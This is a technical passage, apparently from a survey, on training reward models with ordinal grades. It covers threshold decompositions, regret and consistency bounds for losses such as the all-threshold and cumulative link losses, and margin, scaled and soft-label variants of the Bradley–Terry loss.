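The problem also affects developers who don't want to assume equal steps between grades. Suppose a developer numbers the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, because the last step counts four times as much as each other step, and measures error as the distance between these numbers. If the correct grade is the top one, the threshold answers no, yes, yes, yes contain one mistake, with weight 1. Counting the yes answers gives the second-highest grade, an error of 4.

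Equal steps are the only spacing that avoids this problem for every true grade. The row for the lowest grade is convex only if the steps never shrink as the grades rise, and the row for the highest grade is convex only if they never grow. With any other spacing, the guarantee requires the answers to be monotone. The developer could also add up the step sizes instead of counting the steps. In the example, this gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7, which is only 1 away from the correct value of 8, although no grade has the number 7.

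A developer who only wants to discard responses below a 4 doesn't need a grade and can use the answer to question 3, which asks whether the response is better than a 3. Counting the yes answers can reverse that decision. For example, the answers yes, yes, no, yes count as a 4, so the response would be kept even though the answer to question 3 was no.

### When training puts the cut points in order

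Li and Lin prove that at least one of the best solutions for a threshold model has ordered cut points, which make its answers monotone, even if training doesn't enforce the order. Their theorem requires convex costs and a training loss for each question that never increases as the score moves towards the correct side of the cut point.

The proof resembles Cao and colleagues' later one for CORAL, but swaps two neighbouring cut points $\theta_k > \theta_{k+1}$ instead of replacing one with the other. For a response whose grade lies between the two thresholds, the swap can't raise the loss. A response with a lower grade should score below both cut points, and the swap gives question $k+1$ the higher one, which is easier to stay below. Convexity gives this question at least as much weight as question $k$, so the total loss can't rise. The same argument works in reverse for responses with higher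 grades.

If the loss also strictly decreases as a score on the wrong side of a cut point moves towards it, and the training data contain every grade, then every optimal solution has ordered cut points. The logistic loss, the usual choice for reward models, meets the condition on the loss. Cao and colleagues give each question a single weight, while Li and Lin's weights may also depend on the true grade.

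The theorem doesn't cover 0–1 cost, because that cost's rows aren't convex. For 0–1 cost, a developer can impose the order of the cut points directly. Lin's doctoral thesis (2008), also called *From Ordinal Ranking to Binary Classification*, describes one of Chu and Keerthi's methods as a support vector machine for 0–1 cost with an added constraint that keeps the cut points in order.

### Why regret is more useful when raters disagree

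A bound on the error is less informative when the error is unavoidable. Response A exceeds grades 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.25. The best possible answers at these four thresholds are yes, yes, yes and no, and their error rates against a randomly chosen rater are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.25. These rates add up to 0.80, which is also the expected absolute error of the resulting grade, 4, and the lowest average error any grader could achieve on this response.

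If a classifier also answers no to question 3, the grade falls to 3 and the expected error rises by 0.30 to 1.10. This increase is the regret, the part of the error that a better grader could have avoided. It equals the difference between the two error rates on question 3, 0.65 and 0.35.

Lin and Li (2012), in *Reduction from cost-sensitive ordinal ranking to weighted binary classification*, state that the bound holds for regret as well as for error:

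$$\text{regret of the grades} \;\le\; \text{weighted regret of the threshold answers}$$

Under the same conditions as before, if a classifier's weighted error is within 0.05 of the lowest achievable error, the expected cost of its grades is also within 0.05 of the lowest achievable cost, however much the raters disagree.

The proof reverses Li and Lin's original method, using a technique that *Combining Ordinal Preferences by Boosting* calls reverse reduction. It converts any grader's grades into threshold answers, with yes to question $k$ whenever the grade is above $k$. These answers are monotone, so the total weight of their mistakes equals the penalty for the grades.

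The reverse reduction turns the best possible grader into threshold answers whose expected weighted error equals the grader's expected cost. The best possible classifier does at least as well as these answers, so its expected weighted error is at most the best grader's expected cost. The original bound limits the expected cost of the counted grades to the expected weighted error of the classifier that produced them. Subtracting each side's lowest achievable value gives the regret bound.

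Lin and Li also use reverse reduction to extend boosting from yes/no classifiers to graders. The graders in the ensemble take a weighted vote on each threshold question, and the number of questions where "yes" wins gives the weighted median of their grades.

### Are grades harder to learn than yes/no answers?

Learning grades and learning the corresponding threshold answers are equally hard in principle. When the bound applies, a classifier with the lowest achievable error leads to the best possible grades. Conversely, yes/no classification is grading with K = 2, so it can't be harder than grading in general.

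Lin's thesis states this equivalence in terms of learnability. An algorithm can efficiently learn a family of graders if and only if an algorithm can efficiently learn the corresponding family of threshold classifiers. "Efficiently" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the required precision and confidence. Both tasks can still be hard. If the labels had no natural order, as with numbered types of fruit, the threshold questions would be arbitrary and hard to learn. Lin and Li also stress that the equivalence is only qualitative and doesn't account for the number of examples or grades.

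The equivalence requires the expected cost to be V-shaped around the best grade. This is always true for convex costs, but can fail for 0–1 cost when raters are divided. Suppose 40 percent of raters give a response a 1 and 60 percent give it a 5. The raters who chose 1 put weight only on question 1, which they answer no, and those who chose 5 put weight only on question 4, which they answer yes. A classifier that answers no to question 1 and yes to question 4 therefore has a weighted error of 0. Counting the yes answers then gives a grade of 2, 3 or 4, depending on the other two answers, none of which any rater chose. The 0–1 cost of that grade is 1, compared with 0.40 for a 5, so the grade has a regret of 0.60 even though the threshold answers have none.

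An AI judge can also give different grades to the same response. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) evaluates 12 AI judges on 5,000 prompts and responses, with ten sampled ratings each. At least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent grade. If a developer trains a reward model on single ratings from such a judge, even a model that always predicts the most frequent grade will fail to match at least 20 percent of the ratings. That model would have zero regret under 0–1 loss, so further training on the same kind of labels couldn't reduce its error rate.

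Regret is harder to measure than error because the lowest achievable error is usually unknown. Developers can estimate that minimum by collecting many grades for each response in a sample. Low regret doesn't mean the grades are right. If all raters overrate long responses, a model that copies their grades perfectly has no regret.

The regret bound is based on the number of wrong yes/no answers, but training a neural network minimises a smooth loss as a substitute for that number. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (2014) derives bounds that relate such a loss to absolute error.

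### Mistakes that occur together

Mistakes on different thresholds are rarely independent. If an AI judge overlooks a factual error, for example, it may wrongly answer yes to several questions at once. This dependence doesn't affect the bound on the expected error, because the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the error rates whether or not the mistakes are related. With five grades and an average error rate of 0.10, the bound is 0.4 grades.

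Correlation between the mistakes changes how errors in the final grade are distributed. The table shows three possibilities for a response with a true grade of 5, where each of the four answers is wrong with probability 0.10 and the grader counts the yeses.

| When mistakes occur | Correct grades | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
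| Independently | 66% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| All four together | 90% | 0.40 | 1.60 |

If mistakes never coincide, 40 percent of the grades are off by one. If they always coincide, 10 percent are off by four, and the grader rates an excellent response as useless. A developer who looks only at mean absolute error can't tell these graders apart. For squared error, the weights are 7, 5, 3 and 1, so the bound is 16 × 0.10 = 1.60 in all three cases, but only the fully correlated mistakes reach it.

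Correlation can also reduce the error. If the true grade is 3, a wrong no to question 1 and a wrong yes to question 4 cancel out when the grader counts the yes answers. The more often these two mistakes occur together, the further the actual error falls below the bound. Monotone answers never contain both mistakes, so they can cancel only when the answers contradict one another.

Similar reasoning applies to mean grades, which a grader computes by adding up threshold probabilities. In *Improving Ranking Performance with Cost-sensitive Ordinal Classification via Regression*, Ruan, Lin and Tsai prove, without assuming independence, that the squared error of the estimated mean is at most the number of thresholds times the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities. If all four probabilities are off by 0.05, the mean grade is off by at most 0.20. The error reaches 0.20 when all four probabilities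 are off in the same direction, as they would be for a judge that is too generous at every threshold. If two are too high and two are too low, the errors cancel out.

Correlation matters more when developers estimate the error rates from data. The K−1 yes/no examples from one response all come from the same grade, so they aren't independent. The 21,362 responses in HelpSteer2 give 85,448 threshold examples for each attribute, but treating these as independent would make the estimates look more precise than they are. In their bound for new data, Li and Lin avoid this problem by drawing one random threshold question per response, which leaves as many independent examples as there are independent responses. Even the responses in HelpSteer2 come in pairs that share a prompt, so it is safer to calculate the uncertainty from the 10,681 prompts.

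## What does statistical consistency guarantee, and do its assumptions hold for reward models?

Training minimises a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, instead of the number of wrong yes/no answers. Small changes to the network usually leave that number unchanged, so gradient-based training can't use it, and finding its exact minimum can be intractable. Statistical consistency means that minimising the surrogate also minimises the number of wrong answers.

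In *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort work with a precise version called Fisher consistency. A surrogate loss is Fisher consistent for an error measure if, for every possible distribution of responses and grades, every function $f$ satisfies

$$\text{loss}(f) = \text{lowest achievable loss} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{error}(f) = \text{lowest achievable error}$$

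Both minimums are taken over all functions, not only those that a particular network can compute. Both averages are over the whole distribution, as if the developer had unlimited data. Fisher consistency therefore does not establish how many grades training needs or whether the optimiser finds the minimum.

Some papers instead use "consistent" to mean that the answers are monotone. Cao and colleagues call CORAL "rank consistent" because its cut points end up in order, and *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression under Label Noise* (Garg and Manwani, 2019) uses the phrase the same way. Monotone answers can still be wrong, so "consistent" means Fisher consistent from here on.

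### The best grade depends on the error measure

Suppose raters give response E the grades 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.35, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The most common grade (the mode) is 1, the median is 3 and the mean is 2.95. The table gives the expected error of each grade a model could predict.

| Error measure | Predict 1 | Predict 2 | Predict 3 | Predict 4 | Predict 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
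| 0–1 cost | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Absolute error | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| Squared error | 6.45 | 3.55 | 2.65 | 3.75 | 6.85 |

The mode minimises 0–1 loss, the median minimises absolute error, and the mean minimises squared error. The mean here is 2.95, so the best whole-number grade under squared error is 3. The median also gives a 3, but the two can differ widely. If 40 percent of raters give a 1 and 60 percent give a 5, the median is 5 and the mean is 3.4.

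A loss can therefore be consistent for one error measure and inconsistent for another. If a developer trains a model with a loss that finds the median and then reports 0–1 accuracy, the model may score poorly even if it predicts the median perfectly.

### Five losses and what they minimise

Pedregosa and colleagues examine five common losses. In the table, $z_k$ is the model's output for threshold question $k$, and a positive value means yes. In a threshold model, $z_k = s - \theta_k$. $\varphi$ is a convex loss for a single yes/no question, such as the logistic loss $\varphi(t) = \log(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is positive if the answer is right.

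| Loss | Penalty when the true grade is g | Consistent for | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-threshold | $\varphi$ at every threshold | Absolute error | $\varphi$ has a negative slope at 0 and no kink there |
| Cumulative link | Minus the log of the probability of g | Absolute error | The model's probability of yes exceeds 0.5 exactly when $z_k$ is positive |
| Least absolute deviation | Distance between g and a numerical output | Absolute error | None, if the output is rounded to the nearest grade |
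| Least squares | Square of that distance | Squared error | None, if the output is rounded to the nearest grade |
| Immediate-threshold | $\varphi$ only at the thresholds next to g | 0–1 cost | Same as for all-threshold |

The cumulative link loss is the usual way to fit an ordered logit. The logistic curve meets its condition, and so does the normal curve that some statisticians use instead.

All these results assume monotone answers, which the model has to enforce for the immediate-threshold loss. Without this constraint, each output only compares two neighbouring grades. Response E is less likely to get a 2 than a 1, so the answer to question 1 is no. Each later grade is more likely than the one before it, so the other three answers are yes. The predicted grade is one plus the number of yeses, which is 4. With the constraint, the best solution sets all four outputs to the same negative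 value, so every answer is no and the predicted grade is 1, the mode.

Pedregosa and colleagues also construct a consistent loss for any error measure that depends only on the distance between the two grades and never decreases as that distance grows. They do this by weighting the thresholds as Li and Lin do. With linear models, their loss for squared error had a lower squared error than least squares on seven of nine datasets. The differences were small, and only three were statistically significant. Both losses are consistent for squared error, so consistency can't explain the differences.

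### Why the all-threshold loss finds the median

Write $p_k$ for the probability that a random rater's grade exceeds k. A grade above k adds $\varphi(z_k)$ to the all-threshold loss, and any other grade adds $\varphi(-z_k)$. The expected loss for one response is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\,p_k\,\varphi(z_k) + (1-p_k)\,\varphi(-z_k)\Big]$$

Each output appears in only one bracket, so the problem splits into K−1 separate yes/no problems. The slope of a bracket at $z_k = 0$ is $(2p_k - 1)\,\varphi'(0)$. Since $\varphi'(0)$ is negative, moving $z_k$ from 0 towards yes lowers the loss when $p_k$ is above 0.5, and moving it towards no lowers the loss when $p_k$ is below 0.5. The best outputs are therefore yes at exactly the thresholds that most raters' grades exceed, and counting these yeses gives the median.

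For the logistic loss, the best output is the log-odds of yes:

$$z_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

For response E, the threshold probabilities are 0.65, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.25, so the best outputs are 0.62, 0.41, −0.20 and −1.10. Two are positive, so the predicted grade is 3. The outputs are in decreasing order without any constraint, because the probability of exceeding a grade can't rise with the grade.

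The condition on the slope rules out losses such as $\max(0,-t)$, which has a kink at 0. Its expected value is lowest at $z_k = 0$ for every $p_k$ strictly between 0 and 1, so training to the minimum would give the same $z_k$ for all of them. The hinge loss of support vector machines, $\max(0,1-t)$, meets the condition because its kink is at 1.

The cumulative link loss with a logistic curve has the same best outputs as the logistic all-threshold loss. At those outputs, both losses give the correct probability at every threshold, so a developer can calculate the mode, the median or the mean. Least squares finds only the mean, which does not determine the mode or the median.

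### From a small excess loss to a small excess error

Training never reaches the exact minimum of the loss, so developers need to know how much regret can remain when the loss is slightly above it. An excess-risk bound limits the regret in terms of the excess loss. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) notes that having such a bound is a stronger property than consistency, and that some consistent losses lack a uniform bound of this kind.

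Deriving the bound for the logistic all-threshold loss takes three steps. First, if the model's answer to question k differs from the majority's, the expected absolute error rises by $\delta_k = |2p_k - 1|$. For example, changing the model's third answer for response E to yes raises the grade to 4 and increases the expected error by 0.10, from 1.45 to 1.55.

Second, every such mistake raises the loss at that threshold by at least $\delta_k^2/2$, which is about 0.005 for the third answer of response E. On the wrong side, the loss is smallest at $z_k = 0$, where it is log 2. The lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the yes/no answer, which is below log 2 by at least $\delta_k^2/2$.

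Third, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the sum of squares into the square of a sum. There are at most K−1 mistakes, so

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \text{ wrong}} \delta_k^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\sum_{k \text{ wrong}} \delta_k\big)^2}{2(K-1)}$$

The sum in the last numerator is the regret. Rearranging gives

$$\text{excess absolute error} \;\le\; \sqrt{2(K-1)\times \text{excess loss}}$$

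The bound also holds for averages over many responses. With five grades and an average excess loss of 0.02 nats (natural-log units), the excess error is at most $\sqrt{8 \times 0.02} = 0.4$ grades. Pedregosa and colleagues' general theorem implies this bound, but their printed formula for the logistic case is looser and gives 0.8 grades.

Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) proves that smooth losses have the same square-root relationship near the minimum in yes/no classification. For the hinge loss, which is not smooth, the excess error is at most equal to the excess loss.

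Pedregosa and colleagues found no bound for the cumulative link loss, and they show that the all-threshold formula can fail for it. In a version of their example, a response gets the grades 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.998, 0.0015 and 0.0005, but the model's outputs of 0.1 and 0.05 give a 3. The excess loss is about 0.73, so the formula would limit the excess error to 1.71 grades, but the actual excess error is almost 2. When the true grade is 1, the cumulative link loss penalises only the mistake at the first threshold, while the all-threshold loss penalises the mistakes at both. A different bound might still hold for the cumulative link loss.

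### What happens when the model has only one score

The consistency proofs assume that a model's K−1 outputs can be set freely for each response. A threshold model doesn't meet this assumption because all responses share the same cut points. Pedregosa and colleagues point out that their proofs therefore don't apply to it.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose a threshold model can give any response any score and minimises the logistic all-threshold loss. Setting the slope with respect to one response's score to zero gives

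$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sigma(s-\theta_k) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} P(g>k) \;=\; E[g] - 1$$

The left side always increases with the score, so the mean grade alone determines the score. Two responses with the same mean must get the same score and the same predicted grade, even if their medians differ.

For example, every rater gives response F a 3. Response G gets a 1 from 40 percent of raters, a 4 from 40 percent and a 5 from 20 percent. Both means are 3, but the medians are 3 and 4. If the data contain equal numbers of both, the best threshold model gives each response probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of exceeding grades 1 to 4, so it grades both responses 3. For response G, a 3 has an expected absolute error of 1.6 while a 4 would have 1.4, and more data or a larger network wouldn't correct the grade.

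CORAL is a threshold model with this loss, so it isn't Fisher consistent for absolute error, although its outputs are "rank consistent" at the minimum of the loss. OR-NN has a separate output for each threshold, and these outputs aren't guaranteed to be monotone during training, but its loss is Fisher consistent if the network is flexible enough.

Pedregosa and colleagues recover the guarantee by also assuming that the ratio between the odds at neighbouring thresholds is the same for every response. This is the proportional odds assumption of the ordered logit, and they call it very stringent. Under it, the unrestricted solution is itself a threshold model, so restricting the model to that form does not exclude it.

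Yamasaki and Tanaka (2024), in *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem*, study what happens without this condition. Most methods learn the scores and cut points together. They instead have the model learn its scores first, and the developer then chooses new cut points that minimise the error measure they care about on the training data. If the grades follow an ordered logit, the same scores from the logistic all-threshold loss can give the lowest achievable 0–1 error, absolute error or squared error, depending only on the cut points.

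Yamasaki and Tanaka also prove that, for any distribution, using $\varphi(t) = (1-t)^2$ makes the learned score a linear function of the mean grade, so cut points halfway between the grades give the lowest squared error. For the other losses, they expect good results when each response's grades have a single peak and their spread is similar across responses with the same most common grade. They expect poor results when grades often have several peaks, or when equally good responses differ widely in how much raters disagree. Response G has two peaks, at 1 and 4, and response F has no spread.

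Zhong's hypothesis-set bounds account for this restriction by comparing a model with the best one in the set the developer can train. They contain an extra term, the minimizability gap, which is the difference between the lowest average loss of any single model in the set and the average loss if one could choose the best model in the set for each input. Zhong proves such bounds for yes/no and multi-class classification, and *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) extends them to mistakes that are weighted unequally. This extension covers a single weighted threshold question, but not several that share one score.

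For responses F and G, the same idea gives a true but weak guarantee. The two responses need different cut points, so even the best threshold model has an excess loss of 0.68 compared with free outputs. At that loss, the square-root bound limits the excess error to 2.3 grades, while the actual excess, averaged over both responses, is 0.1. The bound still holds when the model is restricted to one score, but the excess loss no longer goes to zero.

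### Which assumptions fail in reward modelling?

The theorems above are about classification in general. The rest of this section examines how far they apply to reward models, mostly by inference from the theorems' assumptions.

Fisher consistency concerns the expected loss, so it doesn't require independent examples. Independence matters when a developer estimates the expected loss from the average loss on the training data. Responses to the same prompt tend to get correlated grades. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 responses, in pairs that share a prompt. If the correlation between grades in a pair were 0.5, these responses would estimate the mean grade about as precisely as 14,241 independent ones. The average training loss would still approach the expected loss as prompts were added, but more slowly than if the responses were independent.

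Repeated raters are a bigger obstacle. If the same ten people grade every response, adding responses gives a more precise estimate of those ten people's standards but little information about anyone else's. The consistency theorem then applies to the distribution of these raters' grades, which may not be the distribution the developer wants.

### Raters with different standards

Suppose a strict rater gives a response a 2 where a lenient one gives a 4. If raters are assigned at random, minimizing a consistent loss recovers the median of the mixed grades. If strict raters mainly grade German responses and lenient raters mainly grade French ones, the model learns to give lower grades to equally good German responses. These grades are unfair, but the theorem still holds because the model has zero regret on data collected in the same way. Best-of-N sampling would still work within each language,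 but using the grades to select training data across prompts would favour French responses. HelpSteer3-Preference has a similar risk, because a different vendor supplied the annotators for its multilingual samples.

Mixed standards also break the condition for single-score models, even when each rater follows an ordered logit exactly. For example, half the raters might set every cut point 2 higher than average and the other half 2 lower. In their combined grades, raising the score from 0 to 1 above an average cut point multiplies the odds of a grade above that cut point by 1.57, while raising it from 3 to 4 above multiplies them by 2.47. In an ordered logit, both factors would be 2.72. One score and ordered cut points still describe the combined grades, but the curve is no longer logistic, so Pedregosa and colleagues' restricted theorem doesn't apply.

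Random mistakes shift the median less than the mean. Garg and Manwani suggest that raters confuse neighbouring grades more often than distant ones. In their example with four grades, raters report a true grade of 1 as 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.725, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05. The median of these reports is 1, but the mean is 1.45. A loss minimised by the median therefore recovers the true grade whenever raters report it more than half the time.

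Garg and Manwani's own remedy corrects the whole loss. They put these error probabilities in a matrix and use its inverse to build a new loss, whose average over the noisy grades equals the original loss on the true ones. If the matrix is right, the model that minimises the original loss on clean grades also minimises the new loss on noisy ones. But the new loss may no longer be convex, and developers have to estimate the matrix. The method also assumes that mistakes depend only on the true grade, so it can't correct for raters who overrate long answers.

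### Training on grades, then using only the ranking

Since a grader can get the grades right without ranking well, a theorem about absolute error doesn't guarantee a good ranking. The best ranking depends on the price of a mistake. Suppose that placing response $y'$ above response $y$ costs $g - g'$ whenever $y$ got the higher grade, and nothing otherwise. Then

$$\text{expected cost of } y' \text{ first} \;-\; \text{expected cost of } y \text{ first} \;=\; E[g] - E[g']$$

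The response with the higher mean grade should come first. In *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025) restate a theorem by Uematsu and Lee that gives the same rule for ranking a whole population. They add that under other misranking penalties, the best score generally has no tractable formula when there are more than three grades.

If every wrongly ordered pair carries the same penalty, a perfect ranking may not exist. Suppose response F always gets a 3, response H gets a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and response J gets a 1 with probability 0.4 and a 4 with probability 0.6. F beats H 60 percent of the time, H beats J 64 percent of the time, and J beats F 60 percent of the time. Each response usually beats one of the others, so a score that ranks any of them last contradicts at least one of these majorities. The mean grades, 3.2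 for H, 3.0 for F and 2.8 for J, avoid the cycle because they also reflect the size of each win.

An even stricter standard requires a score to separate every grade from the next as well as any score could. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes that such a score is not guaranteed to exist when there are three or more grades.

When the cost equals the grade difference, however, the single-score threshold model may be inconsistent for the grade and still be optimal for choosing among responses. The best possible ranking for this cost is by mean grade. The calculation that showed the model's failure on responses F and G also shows that the logistic all-threshold loss produces this ranking for any grade distribution, as long as the network can produce any score. Least squares also ranks responses this way, because its output is the mean.

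This result means that the all-threshold loss still assumes equal steps between grades. At its minimum, the loss ranks by the ordinary mean, even if a developer chose it to avoid treating grades as evenly spaced numbers. The cut points adjust to the data without changing this. To make the last step count four times as much as the others, the developer can multiply the loss at the last threshold by 4. By the same calculation, the scores then follow the mean of the grades renumbered as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8.

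The hinge loss has the tighter bound on grade error but is a worse choice for ranking. If the outputs can be chosen freely, the one that minimizes the loss at each threshold is +1 or −1, which gives the majority's answer but not the size of the majority. Yamasaki and Tanaka found that in threshold models, such piecewise-linear losses concentrate the scores at a few points.

### When optimisation changes the responses

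A reward model learns from a language model's responses, and reinforcement learning then changes that language model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the reward model estimate generally becomes inconsistent after the first update to the language model. Unlimited data would lead to the best reward model for the old responses, which usually isn't the best one for the new responses. The process may therefore never reach the best language model, even with unlimited training.

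Their argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. An unrestricted function could be right about each response separately, so changing how often each response occurs wouldn't change which function minimizes the loss. Fisher consistency in the strict sense therefore still holds after the shift, provided the training data cover every response that the new model might write. A restricted model has to accept errors on some responses to reduce errors on others, and the shift changes how much each error counts.

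The excess-risk bound survives in a weaker form. Suppose no response becomes more than W times as likely as it was in the training data. The excess loss on each response, measured against free outputs, is never negative, so its average can grow by at most a factor of W. This gives

$$\text{excess absolute error on new responses} \;\le\; \sqrt{2(K-1)\times W \times \text{excess loss on old responses}}$$

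Best-of-N sampling can make a response at most N times as likely, because it picks one of N draws. With five grades and an excess loss of 0.02, best-of-16 sampling raises the bound from 0.4 to 1.6 grades. The bound holds even though the method favors responses that the reward model may have overrated, but it requires the same prompts and the same language model as in training.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens (pieces of text) in a response 5 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model limits the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so individual responses can still have extreme ratios.

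Ackermann and colleagues correct the shift by importance weighting, which gives more weight in training to examples that have become more likely. For a comparison, the weight is the product of the probability ratios of both responses:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the language model's probabilities before and after the updates. With these weights, the reward model again approaches the best one for the new responses as the data grow. But the bound on its excess loss is proportional to the largest weight, so a few examples with extreme weights can make the bound useless. Retraining after every update would also take too much computation, so they retrain only at intervals. In experiments on summarising posts and answering chatbot prompts, their method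 produced better language models than standard RLHF, without new labels.

The same correction should be easier for single-response grades, because the weight contains one ratio instead of two. If both responses in a pair have become 100 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 10,000, while each grade would get a weight of 100. Ackermann and colleagues tested only comparisons, so this advantage is still a prediction. Developers can also collect fresh grades on the new responses, which removes the need for weights but requires more annotation each time the language model changes.

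## How do reward models learn from graded comparisons?

The Bradley–Terry loss uses which response the rater preferred in a graded comparison, but not how strongly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most developers reduce the label to a chosen and a rejected response, and no method of using the strength of the preference has become standard.

The strength of a preference gives some indication of how reliable it is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in which annotators marked the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). On new helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7 percent of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 percent of the "better" pairs, 60.9 percent of the "slightly better" pairs, and 54.7 percent of those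 with the weakest label, which is close to guessing.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Let $d$ be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$. Developers have adjusted it for strength in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{margin:} \quad & -\log\sigma(d-m)\\
\text{scaled:} \quad & -m\,\log\sigma(d)\\
\text{soft label:} \quad & -p\,\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d)
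\end{aligned}$$

The margin loss comes from *Llama 2*. One set of margins Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest label to the weakest. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, with weights of 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Soft labels assign a probability $p$ that the chosen response is better, instead of treating this as certain. Afsharrad and colleagues credit soft labels to a paper on Apple's language models and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of $p$.

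The table shows all four losses for one pair with the strongest label. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as $d$ grows, so a positive push widens the gap between the rewards and a negative one narrows it.

| Loss | Loss at d = 1 | Push at d = 1 | Loss at d = 4 | Push at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
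| Soft label, p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

At $d = 1$, the gradients of the margin and scaled losses are both about three times as large as the plain loss's. At $d = 4$, the scaled loss's gradient is close to zero, while the margin loss's gradient equals the plain loss's at $d = 1$. Only the soft-label loss has its minimum at a finite difference. The minimum is where $\sigma(d) = p$, so the four example probabilities give differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

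The scaled loss has the same effect as including each "much better" pair three times in the training data, so it assumes that one such label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. This scaling can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60 percent of raters find response $y$ slightly better than $y'$, and 40 percent find $y'$ much better. The plain loss gives $y$ the higher reward, by 0.41. In the scaled loss, $y$ has a weight of 0.6 and $y'$ has a weight of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so $y'$ gets the higher reward, by 0.69. A developer may want that result, but it depends on the factor of 3, which nobody estimated from data.

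### Did the adjustments help?

Meta found that the margin raised accuracy mainly on pairs with a clear difference. It also pushed the rewards into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins made this split stronger. Meta's researchers saw this as a reason to work on calibrating rewards, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in their distribution. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had since removed the margin because the improvements diminished as the data grew.

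*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used a preference strength that the researchers calculated for each pair, rather than one that annotators chose. A margin on the strong preferences alone brought only minor gains, because the two responses in each of those pairs already differed widely. Soft labels kept the training loss on the same pairs from falling too fast, and combining them with a margin worked particularly well.

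Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 pairs, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score a better response above a worse one. The plain and margin losses both reached 91.5 percent, and the scaled loss reached 92.7 percent. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness grades, the plain loss reached 92.7 percent, the margin loss 93.0 percent and the scaled loss 93.7 percent.

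The advantage nearly disappeared with the same three losses in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, the three language models scored between 52.6 and 52.9, with error bars of about ±3 points.

### An ordered logit for reward differences

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these adjustments is based on a model of how people choose a strength, so developers have to pick the constants by hand. They propose a threshold model in which the score is the difference between two rewards. They use K for the number of strengths instead of the number of grades. The labels run from −K to K, so K = 3 for the HelpSteer comparisons, which have seven labels including 0.

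Between 2K + 1 labels there are 2K cut points, $\zeta_{-K} < \dots < \zeta_{-1} < \zeta_1 < \dots < \zeta_K$. Let $z$ be the label, positive if $y$ is better than $y'$, and let $d = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, which can now be negative. In the ordered logit,

$$P(z \ge k) = \sigma(d-\zeta_k), \qquad P(z \le -k) = \sigma(\zeta_{-k}-d), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

The label 0 covers the interval between $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$. Subtraction gives the probability of each label, and the loss is the negative log probability of the label the annotator chose. Training adjusts the rewards and cut points together.

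For example, with cut points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5 and $d = 1$, the labels from −3 to 3 have probabilities of 0.03, 0.05, 0.11, 0.20, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18. The most likely label is "slightly better", but "much better" still has a probability of 0.18. If $d$ grows to 4, "much better" has a probability of 0.82 and "slightly better" only 0.05. If an annotator marks such a pair "slightly better", the loss is 3.07, and training pulls the rewards closer together. Llama 2's margin loss for the same label would be only 0.05, because it never penalises a difference for being too large.

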